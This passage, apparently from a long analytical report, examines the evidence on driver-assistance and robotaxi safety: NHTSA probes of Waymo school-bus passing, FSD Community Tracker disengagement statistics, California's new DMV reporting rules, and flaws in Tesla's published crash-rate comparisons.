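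Complaints can also be wrong about the cause. AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026) reports that in December 2026 NHTSA rejected claims that Teslas accelerated by themselves and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. A driver who hits the accelerator by mistake may remember braking, so even a large number of honest reports can point to the wrong fault.

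### Waymo and school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 over a single incident. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi coming out of a side street and driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars drive.

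Austin Independent School District in Texas put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News, so it didn't have to rely on somebody choosing to film. The district had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to say that software updates were in place.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and NHTSA followed up by email to ask whether it would (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that an update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

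Neither the video nor the bus cameras could show whether that claim was true. Nineteen violations would be a failure rate of 10% if Waymo's cars had met a stopped Austin bus 190 times, but 0.1% if they had met one 19,000 times. The bus cameras also catch human drivers, so a fair comparison might be possible, but it would need the number of encounters for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

The reports led Waymo to formally recall 3,067 vehicles on 10 December for software it had already updated. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

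In one of the incidents that followed, on 12 January 2026, a remote worker helping the car wrongly answered "No" to a question about whether the bus had active signals, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A bystander's video would have shown the car passing the bus but not the worker's error, so viewers would naturally have blamed the software.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public and that opening an inquiry is not a finding against Waymo.

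The later incidents show that the update did not fully solve the problem, but it may still have helped. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the year after it. The monthly average would have fallen from 6.7 to 2.5, even though most of the incidents came after the update. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is also weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

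### What only the companies could supply

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent detailed questions to Tesla and Waymo. The table compares some of its requests with what the public could offer. The requests to Waymo are from NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

| Question | What an owner or bystander can offer | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|---|
| How often could it have happened? | Their own driving, at most | Tesla: miles per month with FSD on and off. Waymo: how many times each car had met a stopped school bus |
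| What did the software detect and plan? | What the screen showed | Tesla: a timeline from 30 seconds before the first violation. Waymo: video matched to the car's planned path |
| What did people do? | The driver's memory, or a view from outside | Tesla: steering, pedal and attention records. Waymo: video of any remote assistance |
| Has it happened before? | Other public reports | Every related complaint, claim and lawsuit known to the company |
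| Did an update fix it? | Drives before and after | Each relevant software change, with its date and the reason for it |

NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. An owner may sincerely report that there was no time, but investigators need a log to determine whether the car gave a warning and how many seconds passed before the driver reacted.

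Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential, so the complaints could lead the agency to obtain a failure rate that the public never sees.

### What Tesla's data labellers can establish

The nine former data labellers who spoke to Reuters watched clips of both good and bad driving, but only clips that Tesla assigned them. One group, informally called the "trauma team", worked on near misses with pedestrians, and other teams focused on school buses.

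Their testimony is evidence that certain failures occurred. Two of them described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Others described cars entering construction zones or hitting animals without braking.

Seeing many failures is weak evidence of a high failure rate, because Tesla's fleet is so large. At roughly 670 million FSD miles a month, a failure that happens once per million miles would happen about 22 times a day, and one that happens once per ten million miles would happen about twice a day. If Tesla sent clips of these failures to one team, its members could see failures every working day at either rate.

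Seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, but it is also risky to read much into that. Tesla's labelling department in Utah alone had about 300 workers at one point, and former employees who agree to talk to a reporter may be unusually critical. Even if their distrust is well founded, a survey of nine people can't show what most labellers think or how often FSD fails.

The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) went too far when it said that routine speeding "affects every drive and every road". The labellers had told Reuters that speeding appeared regularly in the clips they saw, which does not establish that it affects every drive.

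They came closest to describing a rate when they mentioned two office screens that displayed the miles between driver interventions. One former employee said that the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. This is a more useful lead than the distrust, because Tesla evidently calculates the figure and could publish it.

In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators made reasonable use of the labellers' testimony. They cited the failures the labellers described, then urged NHTSA to collect mileage data and reports of dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash.

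### Details that make a report worth following up

In August 2026, a Tesla driver reported that FSD had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and had nearly driven into a train. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) gives the software version as 14.3.7. NHTSA had already included railroad crossings in its red-light investigation, so even one driver's report could help it check whether a recent version still had the problem.

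The version number lets investigators look for the same fault in other cars running that software and test whether a later update removed it. They also need the exact place, including the lane and direction of travel. They could not have traced the problem to Joppa from a report that said only "It ran a red light in Maryland." The date and time let them work out the sun's position and the traffic light's phase, and help the company find the right recording.

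As in a filmed test, the footage should be unedited, start well before the mistake, and show the screen and pedals as well as the road. The owner should keep the original file, because a copy posted on social media may lose the stored time and location.

The vehicle's log can show what the footage doesn't, such as whether the system was on and whether the driver or the system braked first. Owners of most cars can't easily read the full log, but they can write down the time of the incident and promptly ask the company to preserve the data. Openpilot users have an advantage because they can share the recorded drive with its developers.

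## What do disengagement counts tell us, and what should they record?

The FSD Community Tracker, a crowdsourced log of Tesla owners' drives with FSD, includes the miles in which nothing went wrong, which complaints and videos leave out. Tesla has never published miles per disengagement for its fleet, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, so both Elon Musk and Tesla's critics quote the tracker.

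### How owners log their drives

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest FSD Beta testers, runs the tracker, which he developed with help from a Canadian Tesla driver. Drivers enter problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them later (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The site recognises its top contributors every week. Martinez is critical of Tesla's robotaxi launch, but a Volkswagen executive has praised the tracker as a benchmark.

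The tracker's definitions leave most of the judgement to the driver. A disengagement occurs when the driver has to steer, brake or press the accelerator firmly because of something FSD did. It is critical if the driver considers it a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Choosing the wrong lane is non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator counts as an "intervention", though Tesla and many journalists use that word for takeovers.

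These definitions are sensible, but a nervous driver may log a critical disengagement where a relaxed one logs nothing, and a driver who doesn't notice a red light won't log the car's failure to stop for it.

One of the site's measures is also misleading. It estimates the share of distance driven without disengagements by subtracting the number of disengagements from the number of miles. A driver who had to take over every 13 miles would score 92%.

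The tracker held data from hundreds of thousands of miles by 2025 and from 387 testers by 2026. This is a tiny sample compared with FSD's 10 billion miles, and the testers are volunteers with an unusual interest in the software.

### What Musk and his critics did with the numbers

In January 2025 Musk said of the tracker's latest figures, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." Drivers had gone 724 highway miles between events with version 13.2, up from 85 with version 12.5, but city miles between events had risen only from 21 to 40 (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*).

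Reporters disagreed about what the events were. Hetzner called them critical interventions, but Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled* called the highway figure miles between disengagements. Electrek was probably right, because the tracker's later figures for city miles between critical disengagements are 129 for version 12.5 and 217 for version 13.2, far above the earlier 21 and 40.

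Version 13 had only 8,000 logged miles when Musk shared the figures. Even if all of them were highway miles, 724 miles per disengagement means at most 11 disengagements. By the same Poisson reasoning as the rule of three, 11 disengagements in 8,000 miles is consistent with a true average of about 400 to 1,450 miles per disengagement. The highway figure fell to 624 when the logged mileage nearly doubled, but given that range, the drop could easily be chance.

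The rise from 85 looks too large to be chance, but two points aren't enough to establish an exponential trend. The rise also had a one-off cause, since Tesla had just extended its neural-network approach from cities to highways. Tesla had promised that version 13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. Electrek used the tracker's data to put the gain at about 2.7 times.

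Later in 2025 Electrek used the tracker to argue that FSD was getting worse. Version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles per critical disengagement across 40,000 miles, compared with more than 500 for the other 13.2 versions across more than 50,000 miles. Those figures imply roughly 117 and 100 critical disengagements respectively, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in the rates. Electrek's claim therefore had better statistical support than Musk's, but the drivers and their routes could have changed along with the software.

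Electrek also argued that Musk's praise is a sign that the tracker's data is close to Tesla's internal figures. That may be right, but he may have shared the numbers only because they looked good.

### The peak and fall of version 14

In October 2025 a small group of early-access owners received version 14.1, and miles per critical disengagement rose about twentyfold. Tesla then released version 14.2 much more widely, with a free 30-day trial, and the figure fell sharply. The table gives the tracker's data as of spring 2026. The percentages exclude testers with fewer than 50 miles.

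| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

The peak is 4,109 miles for city driving alone and about 9,300 miles with highways included, but people have given both figures as city miles.

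A stock analyst compared the peak of 4,109 city miles with 809 after version 14.2 came out, and warned about FSD's safety. But 809 is nearly four times the figure for version 13.2, so the warning depends on the peak being real.

The headline figure for version 14.1 may rest on too few critical disengagements to be reliable. If testers had driven about 9,300 miles with one critical disengagement, the 95% interval for the true average would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per critical disengagement. A second critical disengagement over the same distance would have halved the headline figure.

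### Does sparse data explain the fall?

A blogger reanalysed the tracker's data in 2026 and concluded that FSD had not got worse between versions 14.1 and 14.2. The blogger argued that the early figure was unreliable because it came from few drives, and that it fell towards its true value as more drivers logged more miles.

The reanalysis found only one faulty build, 14.3.2, which brought back needless braking and navigation errors. The share of drives with no disengagement fell to 64.5% for version 14.3, while the share with no critical disengagement hardly changed. So drivers didn't consider most of the extra disengagements dangerous. The same build reportedly introduced a more structured way to record why drivers disengaged, which might also have affected the numbers.

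Sparse data is a plausible explanation for the peak, but the reanalysis supports it less well than it seems to. One of its main arguments is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed, falling from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share of drives with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, a factor of about 5.5, which is close to the 5.6-fold fall in miles per critical disengagement. The share without one looks steadier only because it is close to 100%.

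The same mistake affects the test of whether inexperienced trial users caused the fall. Leaving out testers with fewer than 50 miles raised the share of version 14.1 drives without a critical disengagement from 99.4% to 99.8%. Because this was a change of only 0.4 percentage points, the blogger concluded that inexperience didn't matter. But the share of drives with a critical disengagement fell by two-thirds, from 0.6% to 0.2%. With so few events, that drop could be due to chance, but it is hardly evidence that inexperience made no difference.

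The blogger also described the confidence interval for version 14.1 as extremely wide, but plotted one from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, far more driving than the tracker contains. The plotted limits therefore don't reflect the small number of events.

Chance alone may not explain the whole fall. If version 14.1 had the same underlying average as 14.2, 1,642 miles per critical disengagement, testers would have had about a 2% chance of driving 9,263 miles with at most one. If the peak came from two critical disengagements in twice the distance, the chance falls to about 0.1%. People singled out version 14.1 because its figure was the highest of many, so a result with a 2% chance would not be very surprising, but one with a 0.1% chance would be. In that case, the early testers, their routes or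 the software probably differed too.

A better test is to follow the same drivers from one version to the next, which the blogger tried. Only 17 testers had usable data on both version 13 and version 14, and 12 of them improved. If each driver had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least 12 would have improved about 7% of the time. The comparison also can't settle the argument because it treats version 14 as a whole, and the fall happened within that version.

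The 17 included only drivers who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. This left out drivers whose critical disengagements stopped with version 14, which hides improvement, and drivers whose first one came with version 14, which hides deterioration. About three-quarters of the tester records for version 14 had no critical disengagements.

The blogger then extended the trend, which was fitted to six data points, to predict when FSD would match the level at which Waymo supposedly removed its safety drivers. The prediction was about 2031, with a range from 2030 to 2033. The blogger also reports that the 90% interval for miles per critical disengagement spans a factor of about 100 by 2032. If performance doubles roughly once a year, as the fit assumes, a factor of 100 corresponds to more than six years, so the range of dates should be about twice as wide.

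### When drivers take over

Professional testers may take over much more often than owners do. In 2024 AMCI Testing, an independent car-testing firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. Its drivers intervened over 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* compared this with the tracker's figures for version 12.5.1: 31 miles per disengagement and 174 per critical disengagement.

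AMCI said the interventions were necessary for safe operation. If so, they count as critical disengagements, and AMCI's drivers had them about 13 times as often as the tracker's volunteers. If AMCI's count included milder cases, the gap may be closer to twofold. Chance can't explain even the smaller gap, since 75 interventions in 1,000 miles is consistent with a true average of about 11 to 17 miles between interventions. AMCI may have chosen harder roads, its drivers may have intervened sooner, or owners may have failed to log some takeovers.

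These versions are long out of date, so AMCI's rate can't be used to judge FSD now. But AMCI's test director observed that FSD could handle the same junction many times, "only to have it inexplicably fail the next time". A driver who has seen the successes will probably wait longer before taking over, which matters for any disengagement count.

If drivers become slower to take over, miles per disengagement will rise even if the software stays the same. This could affect the newest versions more than the old ones. An Electrek writer who often travels hundreds of miles on version 14 without intervening admitted to becoming more complacent.

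The car's display may add to this. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* reports that owners can now see how many miles the car has driven since the last human intervention. A driver 900 miles into a streak has a small reason to wait another second before intervening. The counter also suggests Tesla's cars already detect the events volunteers have been logging by hand.

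### California's disengagement reports

Both the analyst and the blogger compared FSD with a figure of 30,000 city miles for Waymo, which seems to come from reports that companies file with California's DMV. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise in the year to November 2020. Those figures count disengagements by the companies' own test drivers and use a different definition from the tracker's, so dividing Waymo's figure by FSD's doesn't show how far FSD is behind.

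California required every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report its disengagements and autonomous miles each year. Claims Journal noted in 2020 that these self-reported figures were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the US. The cars covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV (2026).

California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* explains that companies' reports didn't have to include simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, or any testing below Level 3. The reports therefore don't include Tesla owners' miles with FSD, a Level 2 system.

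Companies also had room to decide what counted. According to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, the DMV defined a disengagement as a deactivation after "a failure of the autonomous technology" or when safe operation required one. Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of opinion, especially if the driver acted early and nothing happened. The DMV now describes its old rule as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary or routine one. If the DMV's descriptions differ, companies may well have applied the rule in different ways. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" for this reason.

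Test routes changed too. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles per disengagement, then 11,000 a year later, then 29,945 in 2020. By 2023 the figure was down to 17,311, according to Hetzner, a 42% drop from 2020. It more likely fell because Waymo had moved its test drivers to harder streets and newer software than because the software had become worse. By early 2023, Waymo's cars had driven a million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

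Critics of the industry have used the counts just as freely. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the self-driving company Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which the group said "isn't exactly a vote of confidence". Chance can't explain the fall, because at the 2024 rate Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in its 2025 mileage, and it had 244. But Nuro could have been testing in a busier area or could have told its drivers to be more careful.

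The last possibility points to the worst problem with publishing these counts, which is that a company can improve its figure by having its drivers wait longer before taking over. Suppose two companies test identical software that gets into a doubtful situation once every 1,000 miles, and one in 100 of those situations would end in a crash if nobody intervened. Company A's drivers take over every time, so it reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and has no crashes.

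Company B tells its drivers to take over only when a crash looks likely. They take over in one situation in five, so the company reports 5,000 miles per disengagement. But because they wait, they act too late to prevent one in ten potential crashes, and company B has a crash about once every million miles. A reader comparing the two reports would think company B had the better software.

### What California requires now

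On 28 April 2026, California approved rules that drop the disengagement count (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency dropped the count because the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine or cautious takeovers. The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting.

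California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out four kinds of operating data for companies testing in the state to report. The new reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect.

- **System failures.** Companies must report every takeover by a test driver in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Each monthly report gives the time, the location to within about 11 metres, and the cause in plain language.
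- **Immobilisations.** Companies testing without a driver must report when a car gets stuck, for how long, how they moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.
- **Hard braking.** Companies must report when the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the force of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. This applies on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.
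- **Miles.** Companies must report each car's autonomous miles every month, separately for testing with and without a driver.

Monthly reports with exact locations are a clear improvement on an annual total. They could reveal a cluster of failures at one junction, much as complaints did for FSD at Joppa. The braking rule also requires very little judgement because it sets a numerical threshold that a computer can apply.

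The rule on system failures has a more serious weakness. If a test car misreads a traffic light and sets off on red, every component may be working as its engineers intended. Even if the driver has to brake to prevent a dangerous violation, the company could argue that there was no malfunction to report. The DMV might disagree, because the definition includes degraded performance. But companies again have to interpret a vague term, and the takeovers they leave out could be the most useful for assessing the software's decisions.

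The braking rule doesn't fill this gap because it covers only braking by the automated system, so it misses cases where a car fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't brake. The mileage figures aren't broken down by road or weather, so nobody can use them to calculate whether failures are more common in rain. As before, the rules apply only to Level 3 and above, so they don't cover FSD or openpilot in customers' cars.

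### What a useful report would contain

The DMV was right that raw disengagement counts provide little information, but recording more about each takeover would make the counts far more informative than recording fewer takeovers would. The table compares the tracker and the monthly items in California's new rules with the information outsiders would need.

| Item | Community Tracker | California's new rules | A useful report |
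|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers included | Those that volunteers log | Those that follow a system failure | All of them, logged automatically by the car |
| Who initiated it | The driver | The test driver | The driver, the system or a remote worker |
| Cause | The driver's category | The company's category and description | The driver's reason and a reviewer's, recorded separately |
| Road and conditions | City or highway, and location | Location and time | Road type, speed limit, weather, light and traffic |
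| Software version | Yes | Only if the DMV asks | Yes |
| Miles | By version and for city driving | By car and type of permit | By the same roads, conditions and versions as the takeovers |
| What would have happened | No | No | The result of a replay, scored by rules fixed in advance |

Automatic logging comes first because it keeps people who care about the result from deciding what to record. It is clearly practical, since Wang and Zhou studied more than 16,000 takeovers recorded by software based on openpilot. The log would include thousands of trivial takeovers, such as owners turning into their own driveways, but it is better to record these and filter them out later by a published rule, because analysts can't recover takeovers that nobody recorded.

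A disengagement report should record whether the system or the driver initiated each takeover. A system that detects it is reaching its limits and hands over with ten seconds to spare may be working as it should, but a driver who grabs the wheel without a warning from the system may have caught an error it never detected. In a car with no driver, the nearest equivalent to a takeover is an instruction from a remote worker, so a company that counts only takeovers by people in the car could report none.

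Causes are harder to record reliably. The driver knows why they acted and should say so immediately, with a button or a few spoken words. Someone else should classify the event from the recording, ideally without knowing the software version, so that hopes for the latest release don't influence the result. Large differences between the drivers' reasons and these classifications would also be worth reporting.

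Companies need to break down miles in the same way as takeovers, because ten takeovers in heavy rain could mean one every 50 miles or one every 5,000. Tesla divided the results of its fixed-route tests in Europe by weather and time of day, but not its fleet results. A company that stores the time and place of each drive could use public records to add daylight and weather for its whole fleet.

### Replaying what the driver prevented

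Even a perfect log of takeovers doesn't show how many of them prevented a crash. The best available way to estimate this is counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

The replay starts from the recording of the seconds before the takeover. Engineers load the same software version into a simulator, place the car and everything around it in their recorded positions, and let the software keep driving. They record whether the simulated car hits something, breaks a traffic law, comes dangerously close to another road user or continues safely. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the simulator has to generate what the cameras would have recorded and how other people would have reacted.

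Small differences in assumptions can change the answer. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, when the driver brakes for a stationary queue 60 metres ahead. If the software had braked instead, starting half a second later and slowing the car at 5 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped 10 metres short of the queue. If it had started a second and a half later, the car would have hit the queue at about 22 mph. But if the simulated car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops with 5 metres to spare even after the longer delay.

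A company that chooses its assumptions after seeing the results can make most takeovers look unnecessary. The scoring rules should therefore state beforehand how hard the car can brake, how quickly other drivers react, and how close a pass counts as dangerous. If nobody knows whether a cyclist would have swerved, for example, the report should give results for both possibilities.

The simulator needs testing too. Engineers can stop a recording partway through a drive in which nobody took over, simulate the next ten seconds, and compare the result with what happened. This would test the simulator fairly for ordinary driving but less well for emergencies, because drivers tend to take over before the worst moments.

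The California DMV's new rules require companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave out a failure because its own simulator predicted a safe outcome. A useful report would likewise list every takeover, with the replay's result beside it. The DMV can also ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure, which might let outside experts repeat some of the replays.

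The result would matter a great deal for FSD. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, about 700,000 according to Electrek. That target is very strict because it counts every critical disengagement as a crash the driver prevented, when many would have ended in a traffic violation, a near miss or nothing.

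By June 2026, version 14 as a whole had averaged about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement on the tracker. The national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles is about one per 300,000 miles. If more than about one in 155 of those critical disengagements would have ended in a police-reported crash, FSD without a driver would crash more often than the average human. If the share were one in 1,000, it would crash much less often, provided drivers had logged every dangerous mistake.

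Crash records can't show what share of critical disengagements are dangerous, because they count only the collisions that happened despite the driver's supervision. Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles works out at roughly 2,700 critical disengagements for each major collision, but that ratio doesn't establish that very few critical disengagements are dangerous. Analysts would have to use the replay to estimate the collisions that drivers prevented, then add those to the recorded ones.

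## What is wrong with crash rates that only the company can check?

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. It reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles, based on mileage and airbag data from Tesla. Tesla cited the result as a government finding for more than a year.

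Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued the Department of Transportation to get the data. In 2019 it reported that only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars (13%) had complete mileage records from before and after installation. For many of the others, NHTSA had in effect counted missing miles as zero, which inflates the crash rate. If a group of cars has 13 crashes in 13 million miles but the records include only 10 million of those miles, the rate appears to be 1.3 crashes per million miles instead of 1.0.

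Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. That doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes, because those cars may have been unusual and the data didn't record whether Autosteer was on. NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. The 40% figure had circulated for two years before anyone outside the agency and the company could find the mistake.

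### From quarterly reports to "10 times safer"

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in October 2018. The table compares four sets of its figures, with the ratios calculated from them.

| Period and system | Miles per crash with the system | Miles per crash in other Teslas | US average | Ratio to other Teslas | Ratio to US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2018, Autopilot | 3.34 million | 1.92 million | 492,000 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
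| Fourth quarter of 2022, Autopilot | 4.85 million | 1.40 million | 652,000 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| November 2025 report, FSD on highways | 8.9 million | 5 million | 1.5 million | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| January to October 2025, FSD on all roads | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | Not given | 2.5 | Not given |

The rows aren't comparable over time because Tesla changed what it counted. The 2018 figures included "crash-like events", while the last two rows cover only major collisions, in which an airbag or similar device deployed. The comparison group also changed, from Teslas driven without Autopilot in 2018 and 2022 to manually driven Teslas with active safety features in 2025.

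Between 2018 and 2022, the ratio of Teslas' crash rate without Autopilot to their crash rate with it doubled, partly because the rate without Autopilot rose. One possible reason is that owners were using Autopilot for more of their easy highway driving, which would leave harder miles for manual driving. The ratio could then rise even if neither the software nor the drivers improved.

In December 2023 Tesla wrote that Autopilot was about 10 times safer than the US average and promised more detailed information "in the near future". Chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja made the same claim for FSD in July 2025, and board chair Robyn Denholm repeated it at the November shareholder meeting. Musk showed a chart at that meeting claiming "85% less crashes", or about seven times safer. Tesla was still using that figure in 2026.

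### Airbags compared with tow trucks

For the US average, Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If a car is towed with a bent wheel after a crash that didn't set off its airbags, both it and the lightly damaged car that hit it count towards that average. The same crash in a Tesla using FSD would not count as a major collision.

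Tesla argues that the tow-away sample is the federal source closest to its own definition. But Reuters found that the federal data also recorded airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the federal data. The claimed factor of 10 fell to about three, and two other researchers agreed with his result.

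Benedetti said this didn't mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. His correction also applied to figures that combined FSD with Autopilot. Tesla removed Autopilot from its figures in November 2025 but kept the tow-away baseline. If the mismatch inflates the newer claim by the same factor, seven times safer would fall to a little over two times safer.

Tesla acknowledges that some of its assumptions could bias the US average in either direction. For example, police never hear about many crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. This is a fair point, but police probably hear about a larger share of the crashes that need a tow truck.

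### New cars compared with old ones

According to Reuters, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so Teslas' newer safety equipment should lower their crash rate even without FSD.

Tesla's European dossier helps to show how much this could matter. On North American highways in 2025, its oldest cars, which have no active safety features, had 0.643 major collisions per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with those features had 0.213, and cars using FSD had 0.118. FSD's rate was therefore about 5.5 times lower than that of the oldest cars, but this factor has two parts:

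5.5 = 3.0 (old Teslas to newer ones) × 1.8 (newer Teslas to FSD)

Ten-year-old cars probably also have different owners and uses, so the 3.0 does not come only from safety equipment. None of it comes from FSD, yet Tesla presents the older group as the most representative of the average vehicle on the road.

Koopman found another problem with using old Teslas to represent the average car. Away from highways, they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 in Tesla's figure for the average US car. Either the old Teslas have safer drivers and roads than average, or the two figures count different crashes.

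### Crashes that may be missing

Koopman argues that Tesla's five-second attribution window leaves out relevant crashes because drivers can take much longer than that to respond to an unexpected danger. Federal reporting uses a 30-second window.

As a rough guide to the effect, a longer window would have raised the number of crashes after apparently accidental disengagements in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation from 43 to 55, or by 28%. If FSD's highway crashes rose by the same proportion, its rate would still be 29% below that of manual driving, compared with 45% in Tesla's figures. The window probably matters, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

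Tesla also relies on cars to report their own crashes, and a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. In the lawsuit over a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed Naibel Benavides, Tesla said it had no crash report from the car, but the car had sent one.

Missing reports clearly distort a comparison with the US average, because police can still record a crash that destroys a car's transmitter. They distort a comparison between Teslas less, since manually driven cars lose transmitters too. FSD's advantage on highways would disappear if Tesla had missed about 115 FSD crashes, on top of the 142 it counted, and none in manual driving.

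The most serious crashes are still the worst ones to leave out of the data. Tesla says it doesn't publish a death rate for FSD because its cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that the company must know about many of the deaths from lawsuits and the reports it files with NHTSA.

### How highway driving flatters FSD

Tesla's November 2025 report included manually driven Teslas with active safety features, so readers could compare FSD with those cars and avoid the problems with the US average. FSD drove 8.9 million highway miles per major collision and those cars drove 5 million, which gives Koopman's ratio of about 1.8.

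For all roads combined, FSD's larger share of highway driving (63% of miles, against 46% for manual driving) distorts the comparison. Tesla's US baseline is one major crash per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, or 0.67 and 1.98 per million miles. If FSD made no difference on either kind of road, the rates would be:

FSD: 0.63 × 0.67 + 0.37 × 1.98 = 1.15 major crashes per million miles

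Manual: 0.46 × 0.67 + 0.54 × 1.98 = 1.38 major crashes per million miles

FSD would go about 19% farther between crashes just because owners use it more on highways.

Tesla estimated the US baselines for highway and non-highway driving. Federal data aren't split the same way, so Tesla divided the US average according to how much more often its own manually driven cars crash off highways than on them. For its claim of "7x fewer minor collisions", Tesla didn't use a national count of minor collisions but estimated the national rate from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet.

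Koopman also criticised the split between highways and other roads, but one of his comparisons is flawed. He noted that Tesla's baseline crash rate is about three times higher off highways, while NHTSA's death rate is 1.92 times higher on rural roads, and concluded that the two differed by a factor of 5.7. Rural roads aren't the same as highways, and a death rate can legitimately differ from a rate of airbag deployments.

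The mix of roads appears to matter even more in the dossier's finer breakdown than in the simple calculation. With all roads pooled, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving with active safety features. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual group, with its own crash rate on each type of road, the reduction would have been 48%. FSD's miles between major collisions would then have been 1.9 times the manual group's, down from 2.5 times.

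Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, had made a similar adjustment to Tesla's Autopilot figures in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). Tesla's reports implied that cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Adjusting for road type reduced this to 10%, and adjusting for drivers' ages as well turned it into an 11% increase.

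Goodall had to estimate the missing details from other studies, so the 11% isn't good evidence that Autopilot made driving more dangerous. But it shows that reasonable assumptions about roads and drivers could reverse Tesla's result. Tesla had the records to replace those assumptions with measurements.

### Tesla's best evidence

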